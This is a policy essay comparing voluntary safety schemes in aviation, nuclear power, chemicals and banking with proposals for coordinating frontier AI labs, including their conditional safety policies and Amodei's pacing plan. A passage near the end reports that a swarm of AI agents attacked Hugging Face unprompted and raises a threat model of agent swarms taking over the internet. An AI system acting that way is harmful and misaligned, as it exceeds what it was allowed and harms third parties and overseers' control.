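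Learmount, who reported the launch for *Flight International*, quoted IATA as saying that airlines at the time underwent over 70,000 audits, at a cost of more than $3 billion worldwide. IATA did not say what period the count covered. *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*, a case study of IATA's safety programmes, puts the cost of overlapping audits during the 1990s at the same sum.

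*Delving Into IOSA* (Rosenkrans, 2010) describes the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which then covered about 900 standards and recommended practices, on subjects from cargo handling to pilots' procedures. Each airline chose one of eight accredited audit companies, which listed every failure to meet a standard. The audit was hardly a formality, since some airlines had more than 400 shortfalls. An airline had up to 12 months to correct its shortfalls, and a place on the register lasted 24 months.

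Even with this much to gain, airlines were slow to join. IATA completed only 39 audits in 2004 and struggled to persuade many of its own members to commit. That autumn the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to accept the audit when American airlines took on foreign code-share partners. In 2005 IATA waived its management fees and made the standards free to everyone. It also offered airlines in Africa and Latin America more than $3 million from aircraft and engine makers to help them qualify. A year later the UN's aviation body told regulators and airlines to set up self-auditing, which many lacked the expertise to do alone.

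IATA made the audit a condition of membership in 2009 and agreed to pay for it. Twenty-three airlines lost their membership as a result. *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance* counts 150 non-members among the 388 airlines on the register, and takes this as a sign that certification itself had significant value. IATA could risk expelling airlines because it had already given most of them good reasons to stay.

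The audit prevented less duplication than the launch figures suggested it might. IATA estimated that by September 2010, 1,004 completed audits had replaced 1,810 audits by code-share partners, fewer than two each. IATA now reports over 450 registered airlines and more than 6,400 redundant audits avoided, still far fewer than 70,000.

Wide membership also limited how strict the audit could be. IATA's senior audit adviser told a symposium in 2010 that IATA had to avoid requirements that a large share of the world's airlines could not meet. Most new ideas entered the audit as recommended practices, which an airline could ignore and still pass. Even so, IATA was surprised by how many airlines adopted them.

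Airlines also controlled who saw the results. The public register gave only an airline's name, and IATA released the full report only with the airline's permission. In 2007 the US carrier Colgan Air corrected the problems its audit had found and went on the register. One of its aircraft crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. US accident investigators noted that the audit had found the airline's internal checks ineffective. If those checks had worked, the airline might have caught problems with its pilot training records. The FAA's inspector for the airline knew of the audit but did not have a copy.

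Comparing the accident rates of registered and unregistered airlines can easily give a misleading picture of the audit's effect. Suppose that 300 airlines have one accident per million flights and another 100 have three. If the safer airlines all register and the others never apply, the registered group will have a third of the others' accident rate even if the audit has changed nothing. Airlines do select themselves in this way. The chief operating officer of one audit company told the 2010 symposium that many operators had a preparatory visit and never came back for the audit. Airlines in poorer countries often lacked the money to qualify, and they may also have had older aircraft and weaker regulators.

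A better test would compare each airline's safety record before and after its first audit, especially for airlines that took the audit only because of the 2009 membership rule. IATA's description of the programme gives the number of audits saved but no accident rates. The programme is good evidence that a useful member-only benefit can bring many companies into a broad scheme, but much weaker evidence that the scheme made flying safer.

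### Hostages of each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The operators feared that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so even the best operator had a stake in how the worst one behaved.

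INPO relies on peer review. Its inspection teams include engineers from other companies' plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. The institute rates each plant and discusses the ratings privately with the companies' chief executives, so the head of a poorly run company has to face the others. A low rating can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting them.

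INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a reactor. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice given the Commission its assessment of a plant. The Commission then made its own inspection each time, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees later argued that private regulation works only if a public authority, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", can step in.

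The closest parallel between nuclear power and AI may be the threat of a shared disaster, since a catastrophe caused by one lab's model could bring harsh rules for every lab. But most of the nuclear companies sold electricity as regulated monopolies in separate territories, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a faster rival. AI developers lack that protection, and a broad AI scheme would have to overcome their fear of being undercut.

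The nuclear case also gives only limited support for choosing a broad scheme over a targeted one. The industry had only a few dozen operators, so the institute could include all of them and still be small. Because every operator joined, nobody can measure the institute's effect by comparing members with nonmembers.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry allows such a comparison because many firms stayed outside its main voluntary scheme. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

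The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its members, about 180 firms that together made most of the industry's output, signed up to ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered procedures and left the results to each firm. One required firms to keep reducing waste but set no target, and King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could have satisfied it.

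Each firm assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the report, but nobody from outside had to check it. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". To apply gentler pressure, the association held thousands of meetings a year where firms could share techniques and leading companies could press the laggards to improve.

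Firms with poor records may join a scheme like this to hide among better firms (adverse selection), or firms may join and then make little effort because nobody checks (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, since the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails and no single firm bears all the harm.

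King and Lenox looked for these problems in government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. Since a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, King and Lenox calculated each plant's emissions as a weighted sum:

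plant's emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ pounds that count as a reportable spill)

A pound of arsenic, which is reportable from the first pound, therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's level with the level expected for its size and line of business.

The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and heavily dependent on chemicals, as one would expect, since these firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than comparable firms. A scheme that attracted the worst polluters would do more good than one that attracted firms with little left to improve, if it got them to pollute less, but King and Lenox found no evidence that membership had made firms improve any faster.

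Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Improvement across an industry is therefore not enough to show that a voluntary scheme is working.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought King and Lenox's results were hard to interpret. One of King and Lenox's models showed members improving more slowly than other firms, but it did not correct for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. Another model made that correction and showed no clear effect, but few plants had changed membership status, and the data on plants' output were unreliable.

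Their own approach relied on each company joining as a whole. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for a reason that has nothing to do with pollution in Louisiana. They used such outside reasons to predict membership, which let them separate the effect of the scheme from the character of the firms that chose it. This works only if a cleaner process at one plant doesn't also make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants.

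An early draft of their study covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, and the version published in 2013 covers 3,278. In the draft, members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to similar plants outside the scheme. In several calculations, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. The average plant was reducing this figure by 6 percent a year, so joining cancelled out roughly a year of progress. The scheme led a few plants to reduce their pollution, but it led many more to increase it.

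The uncorrected figures make Responsible Care look like a great success. Members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 percent at other firms. Promoters of AI standards should be wary of similar figures that show signatories to be safer than other developers.

The same researchers found that members' performance on accidents did improve, in a study of 2,963 plants over the same years (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from steady pollution falls on the neighbours. A weak scheme may therefore spread good practice that firms already want, but fail where members would have to pay to protect someone else.

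The association later tightened the scheme. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders had to verify. In 2005 it made independent certification compulsory for every participant, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, together with clear and impartial checks. Certification supplies the checks and can expose a firm that ignores the standard, but it won't make a firm cut its pollution if the standard lets each firm choose its own target.

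### What would make AI developers join

Responsible Care's main reward was a better reputation for the industry, which firms could enjoy without joining. Customers can reward members directly, but the general public does so less often than surveys suggest. *Green Seal and SCS* (Stewart, 2023) describes the first two American eco-labels, both founded in 1989. Consumers were then telling pollsters that they would pay more for environmentally friendly products, but few did. By 1994, two years after it published its first standards, Green Seal had certified products from only nine companies.

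Both organisations turned to institutions such as government agencies, schools and large companies, whose written purchasing policies did more for the labels than sympathetic shoppers did. Green Seal spent years helping institutions write these policies, which gave manufacturers a reason to seek its label. Its certifications rose in the 2000s as the policies spread, and rose faster after the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended particular labels to federal buyers in 2016. Stewart reports that each organisation has now certified tens of thousands of products.

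AI developers could benefit in a similar way because they sell to large organisations, although they do not depend on one another as code-share partners do. If every bank and hospital group tested a model before buying it, a single test that all of them accepted would save developers a lot of work. In March 2025 the engineering association IEEE approved a standard for buying AI systems, which these customers could use as a starting point. But Mueller and Yoo report that developers' documentation of their models varies widely and often lacks the detail an outsider would need to evaluate the models. Until developers publish comparable results, buyers will find it hard to rely on one another's checks.

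Regulators could help, as the FAA did when it accepted the airline audit. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to support the EU's AI Act, and following them should make it easier for a developer to show that it obeys the law. In the United States, the main legal benefit of following a standard, which Mueller and Yoo describe, is better evidence of reasonable care if someone sues. The value of that evidence is uncertain because courts are still working out how negligence law applies to AI. A developer can also get this benefit without joining a scheme, which is good for coverage but doesn't help the scheme recruit members.

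Insurance is the largest gap. AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which nearly every operator needs and which can charge operators more for a bad safety rating. Signing on to a standard can also put a developer at a disadvantage. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a developer that claims to follow a standard and doesn't takes a legal risk that a competitor making no such claim avoids. That risk makes promises more credible, but it also gives lawyers a reason to advise against making them.

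A promoter of a broad AI scheme should therefore approach large buyers, insurers and regulators before trying to recruit the whole industry. Most of the rewards these groups can offer would appeal to companies that sell AI to cautious customers. Those rewards would have much less effect on a developer that gives its model's weights away, since it needs no buyer's approval to publish them. If that model is dangerous enough, even a scheme that includes every commercial supplier could leave out the developer whose participation matters most.

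## Why a dominant developer may refuse, weaken or leave a broad scheme

A broad scheme can recruit a hundred companies and still fail if it misses the two or three that do most of the dangerous work. Critics of broad schemes expect this wherever a few firms hold most of an industry's capability. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The scheme reduces the risk only if the largest firms change what they do.
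2. Those firms bear most of the cost of changing.
3. They get little in return when small firms change.
4. They can therefore refuse to join, insist on weaker terms or leave later, and the remaining members cover little of the risk.

In the hypothetical seven-firm industry, a scheme without the three largest firms would cover 25 percent of the market. If only those three had frontier models, the scheme would cover none of the frontier risk, even though four of the seven firms had signed.

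### Whether the scheme needs the largest firms

A broad scheme needs the largest developers to protect the public from the gravest harms, if size is measured by capability rather than sales. If three of the four American labs at the top of Epoch AI's May 2026 ranking restrict a dangerous capability and the fourth sells it, the public is still exposed, so each of the four has something close to a veto over the scheme.

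The claim is much weaker for everyday harms. Hundreds of small companies sell chatbots that can give bad medical advice, and a scheme that improved half of those chatbots would help many patients whatever the dominant labs did. Even for the gravest harms, agreement among the largest firms isn't enough for long, because other developers have been matching frontier capabilities within months.

### Who pays and who gains

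Large firms do more of the risky work, so they probably pay most of the total cost, but they may pay less relative to their size. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $2 million a year. A company with Anthropic's revenue could easily afford that, while a start-up with twenty employees might have to close.

Delay is different because it reduces a leading lab's lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, quotes an October 2026 message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A prospectus lists whatever might go wrong, so the warning is evidence that safety measures could slow Anthropic, but not of how much.

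But a large firm also captures more of the benefit. In the earlier seven-firm calculation, the three largest firms adopted the standard unprompted as long as none of them had a lead to lose. Consistent with this, the firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be large.

If Amodei (2026) is even partly right, safety practices can also help a dominant lab hire people whom every rival wants. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that other companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he thinks a leading company can put more pressure on the others to improve. He gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

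Large firms therefore don't always lose by joining, but a leader can lose if it accepts costly restraints that its closest rivals don't. Benefits to recruitment and reputation may cover the cost of running a test, but they are less likely to make up for months of delay while a competitor sells a better model.

### What small firms can offer a large one

If the four smallest of the seven firms adopt the standard, the industry gains 25 and the largest firm receives 30 percent of that, or 7.5. The largest firm receives this whether or not it joins, so the gain gives it no reason to join.

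The small firms could change this by promising to adopt the standard only if the largest firm does. When the firms were racing, adopting alone left the largest firm worse off by 0.5. With the small firms' conditional promise, adopting would leave it better off by 7, so it would join. But if the four small firms did only 1 percent of the dangerous work and everything else stayed the same, their promise would be worth only 0.3 to the largest firm. That is less than the 0.5 it would lose by adopting, so it would still refuse.

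So the critics are right about small firms only where those firms account for little of the risk. This is roughly the case at the AI frontier, where a developer of modest chatbots has no dangerous capability to withhold and so nothing to offer in exchange for a dominant lab's restraint. Such a developer can still help protect the industry's reputation and make common tests more useful to customers. A dominant lab might therefore join a broad scheme for shared tests or incident reports even if it would refuse a broad agreement to slow down.

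### Refusing, weakening and leaving

A dominant firm can refuse to join, as Meta did with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It can also join and bargain for a weaker standard, which the other members may accept to keep the firm in.

However, weak terms don't prove that a dominant firm demanded them. In IATA's airline audit, most of the pressure for leniency came from the bottom of the industry. A broad AI scheme could face pressure from both small developers, which might object to expensive tests, and the leading labs, which might object to delays.

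The threat to leave is strongest when membership itself brings few benefits. An airline that left IATA's register risked losing partners and facing more inspections, while a bank that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost much less.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The alliance began in April 2021 with United Nations backing. It started with 43 members, and Mark Carney, later Canada's prime minister, helped establish it, according to e-mc2.gr's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Pauses as Future Hangs on Upcoming Vote* (2025). Members pledged to bring their lending and investment into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 member banks, which held more than 40 percent of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

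Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024 on a promise to expand oil and gas production. By the following January, six major US banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, had left the international climate banking alliance. TerraDaily reported that Canadian and Japanese lenders followed, and Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections* reports that major British members left too.

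In April 2025 the remaining members voted to stop requiring banks to set targets consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Grogan-Fenn (2025), in *Zeroing Out*, reports that several other prominent banks still left before the alliance suspended its work in August. According to UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted the alliance, the alliance's steering group asked members on 27 August to vote on replacing the membership organisation with a set of guidance. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

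The dates suggest that politics mattered more than dominance in the US banks' departure from the net-zero banking alliance. The banks were already huge when they joined, and they stayed for more than three years. Membership became politically riskier in late 2024, with no change in the banks' size. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some US lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust rules. This was the reverse of a member-only benefit, because a bank could escape the accusation by leaving, even if it kept all its climate targets.

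The pattern across countries supports the same conclusion, since banks further from American politics were more willing to stand by the goal in public. Nordea, a large Nordic bank, stated when the vote began that it would keep its targets. Southeast Asian banks made similar statements after the closure, according to Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts*. These are the banks' own accounts and don't show what happened to their lending.

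Market structure may explain more of what followed. The Canadian, Japanese and British banks did not face hostile governments at home. Some may have left because they do a lot of business in the United States, and others because a bank that keeps restricting its loans can lose clients to banks that have stopped. The order of departures fits both explanations. The remaining members closed the organisation rather than continue without the American banks, which suggests they valued it less once those banks had gone.

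Banks also lost little by leaving. Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) notes that the alliance's guidance on setting targets remains publicly available. A bank can use it without joining an alliance.

The alliance is an imperfect test of the critics' argument because world banking is much less concentrated than frontier AI. At its peak, the alliance's nearly 150 members held a little over 40 percent of the world's banking assets, an average of about 0.3 percent each, so no single bank could make it fail on its own. For AI, its history is mainly a warning that a change of government can turn membership into a liability, and that weakening the rules after the largest members leave may not stop the others from leaving.

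### Chickens and eggs

Gould (2025), in *Five insights from farm animal economics*, published by Open Philanthropy, observes that welfare reform has come more slowly in the American chicken industry, where four companies process most of the chicken, than in the more fragmented egg industry. He suggests that consolidation may make it harder to win reforms from companies, and that a fragmented industry struggles to coordinate its lobbying against welfare laws. A few large AI labs could similarly organise against a standard more easily than hundreds of small ones.

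But the two industries differ in other ways that could produce the same result. California banned battery cages and the sale of eggs from caged hens, wherever the hens lived, so egg producers had to change if they wanted to sell in the largest American state. That law does not cover chickens raised for meat. Egg campaigns mostly asked for the removal of cages, while chicken campaigns have asked for slower-growing breeds and more space, which raise the cost of every kilogram of meat.

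Campaigners also put much of their pressure on companies that buy eggs and chicken, asking them to stop selling products from the worst farms. If a few supermarket and restaurant chains can force a change, the number of producers may not matter much. Gould makes the comparison in one sentence and gives no figures, and two industries are too few to separate the effect of concentration from the effects of law, cost and campaign tactics.

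Gould also describes a case where concentration led to restraint. In 2022 the third- and seventh-largest US chicken producers merged, and the new company raised prices and cut supply. He estimates that this reduced national production by 0.26 to 0.57 percent, or 24 to 52 million birds a year. Producing less was profitable because it raised prices, whereas better conditions for the birds mostly add to costs. A dominant firm's willingness to hold back therefore depends on whether doing so is profitable, and concentration can make it more or less profitable.

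### The conditions in the labs' own safety policies

The leading AI labs have written a version of the critics' argument into their own policies, and the wording shows which competitors each lab is watching. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) includes such voluntary commitments in its comparison of six forms of AI governance because Rost considers them the mechanism that actually applies to the most capable systems.

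Anthropic changed its policy most openly. In earlier versions, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other frontier developers did. A February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this approach. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" and argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

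Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a further reason why Anthropic changed its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. That gave the company a reason not to make the declaration, so a strict promise could have made it less honest in its risk assessments.

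Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier commissioned the case studies of standards in other industries, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy was still "massive". The change matters because a company that reserves the right to amend a promise has to change the text in public before it acts differently, while a company whose promise already contains the condition can act differently as soon as it judges that the condition has failed.

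The appendix covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
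| Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can | One competitor without a convincing argument is enough to prevent the promise from applying |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic does not promise to delay |

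Suppose three labs have highly capable models, and Anthropic and one other are careful while the third is reckless. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it is not alone in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic's obligation to match its competitors takes effect if the reckless lab adopts excellent safeguards and can prove it, but not if a hundred smaller developers adopt them instead.

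Because Anthropic requires strong evidence, a rival that is careful but secretive has the same effect on its promise as a reckless one. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge, which depended on every rival slowing down too, as "a pledge that never has to be kept", reasoning that at least one rival would always refuse. This is too pessimistic if the relevant rivals are few and can inspect one another, but it is fair if the condition extends to anyone who might build such a model.

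These clauses may already matter. "Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic meets if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is probably the cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

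The independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or when it expects them, so outsiders can't tell whether a promise to delay now applies.

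OpenAI's condition is easier to trigger, because a single competitor can meet it, but it limits how far the company can relax its safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a model with a high or critical level of dangerous capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and it may relax only the safeguards in the same area of risk. It must also announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

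Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, arguing that they protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones. Its own adoption could depend on whether those organisations did so. The relevant organisations are those whose models reach the framework's critical capability levels, which excludes most companies that sell AI products.

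None of these conditions depends on what the whole industry does. Anthropic even uses "industry-wide" in a narrower sense. It thinks outside bodies should eventually govern "all relevant frontier AI developers", and in a footnote it asks those bodies to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. To keep these promises in force, a promoter therefore needs the few companies at or near the frontier to agree, and evidence that each is complying. A scheme with many other members would help only if it also included those companies.

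### Restraint without an agreement

A lab with no obligation to hold back may still do so. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In November, it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models that month so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

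These steps count against any prediction that a dominant lab will never move first, but they are hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, so investors may not have seen the delay as costly, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

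Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. At the same time, Amodei proposed a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint a leading lab will accept when its rivals are bound too, though Anthropic calls the 14-day rule an experiment and a first small step.

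Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous self-improvement is six model generations away. At 14 days per generation, the rule would add only twelve weeks.

A promoter who tried to close this gap would have to ask which rivals count. Anthropic's appendix includes competitors who will "soon" have a highly capable model but does not define "soon". Three of the seven developers within ten points of the top in Epoch AI's May ranking were Chinese, and Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. An agreement among the American labs alone might therefore leave the condition unmet. Before negotiating, a promoter could ask each lab which competitors it has in mind and what evidence it would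 accept from them, since each lab can currently settle both questions for itself when it decides whether its promise still applies.

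## The case for starting with the dominant labs

Some promoters would negotiate with the dominant labs first, because their agreement matters most and their refusal could wreck a broad scheme. If four developers build nearly all the models that could do catastrophic harm, an agreement among those four would cover nearly all of those models. Four companies should also agree sooner than forty would, and on stricter terms, because they do not have to weaken the text to satisfy dozens of members. They can monitor one another more easily, and because they lead the industry, their practices may become the benchmark for everyone else.

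Only the last of these claims is about firms outside the group. It matters most in the long run, because followers soon catch up.

Some people think the group is even smaller. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a September post by Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence". Epoch AI's May ranking had four American labs within five points of the top, so a two-member scheme would probably have missed close rivals. Sacks also thought the two labs could slow down without any agreement or permission, because lawsuits and customers already punish labs for unpredictable models. He may be right if their lead is widening, as he says they claim, since a lab far ahead loses little by waiting. But each still has to worry about the other. In the seven-firm race, the largest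 firm refused to slow down alone and agreed only when its closest rivals did the same.

### What a small group makes easier

The advantage of small numbers is clearest in agreements to pause. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work each time a model fails. The other developers would then pause related work too, and resume only once adequate safeguards are in place.

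Suppose each member has a 10 percent chance of such a failure in any quarter (an invented figure). The chance that at least one failure stops the whole group is then 34 percent with four members and over 98 percent with forty. Forty members would hardly ever be able to work, and they would be tempted to make the test easier until models rarely failed it. This overstates the problem if the other thirty-six firms build models too weak to fail, but including those firms would then add little safety.

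A small group can also correct its mistakes sooner. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI companies' commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases so it can improve it. He thinks research alone could take decades to produce mature standards. He suggests that critics focus less on a commitment's lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise it and whether they settle the questions they left open. Four labs could revise a shared text every few months, which a consensus body with members from dozens of countries would struggle to do. But frequent revision can also weaken a standard. Karnofsky later led a rewrite of Anthropic's policy that made some of its promises conditional on what rivals do.

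The claim that a few labs can watch one another is weaker. A lab can see when a rival releases a model, but not how the rival trained it, what it tested or which models it uses internally. With few members, there are fewer places to inspect, but someone still needs access to them.

### Ball's opt-in certificates

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues for starting with the frontier labs. Dangerous new capabilities will probably appear there first, giving governments a preview of what many more people will soon be able to do. A government can also keep track of a few firms without hiring many more staff. Those firms tend to lead the industry in capability, market share and resources, so Ball expects others to treat their practices as a benchmark.

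Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models. He expects any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so a rule covering every model above a fixed level of capability would soon apply to small firms. A capability that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million next year and $1 million the year after. Rules for leading companies avoid burdening the small firms that arrive later, but those firms will have the same capability. Ball accepts this, since he thinks nobody can control all AI development and hopes for only "a modicum of order".

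His proposal works as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which audits it every year.
3. A certified developer gets a *safe harbour*, meaning that people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model cannot sue it for damages.
4. The developer loses this protection if it fails to comply, or if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
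5. If a private body is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection.

This member-only benefit would appeal most to dominant labs, because people who sue tend to pick the defendant with the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, a product from a Chinese start-up that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone had used it to cause harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its part. A large lab might therefore pay a lot for the certificate, while a start-up with few assets might not seek one.

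Ball includes the fifth rule to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient body, since all the others could lose their protection after one client's disaster. The threat may be less credible in a concentrated market. If a single body certified three of the four leading labs, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and a government might hesitate to do that. The safe harbour also removes the fear of lawsuits, which helps make labs careful, so the public gains only if the certified standard protects people better than that fear did. Developers can choose whether to join, but labs and promoters cannot create the scheme on their own because a legislature has to act first.

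### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

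| Step | What it involves | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and their training | Each frontier company, which can start alone |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Frontier companies in democratic countries, with government support for some measures |
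| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance | The United States, other democracies and authoritarian states |

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is a much smaller concession, because Amodei's first worry is what labs do with models before they release them.

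Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about the penalties, but an evaluator can be useful without them. A lab that will hold back only if its rivals do needs to know what they are doing. Evaluators in every frontier lab could give it evidence instead of guesses, while an evaluator in one lab would make only that lab's promises more believable.

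The second step includes the costly restraint. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives the example of a capability checkpoint. Once a model can break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain particular safety certifications before developing or releasing it further. The labs could also limit the computing power they use in training or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei says some such agreements would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules.

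Amodei prefers regulation of all US frontier companies to a voluntary agreement among the leading labs. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation the most effective method because it also reaches companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". But laws take time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

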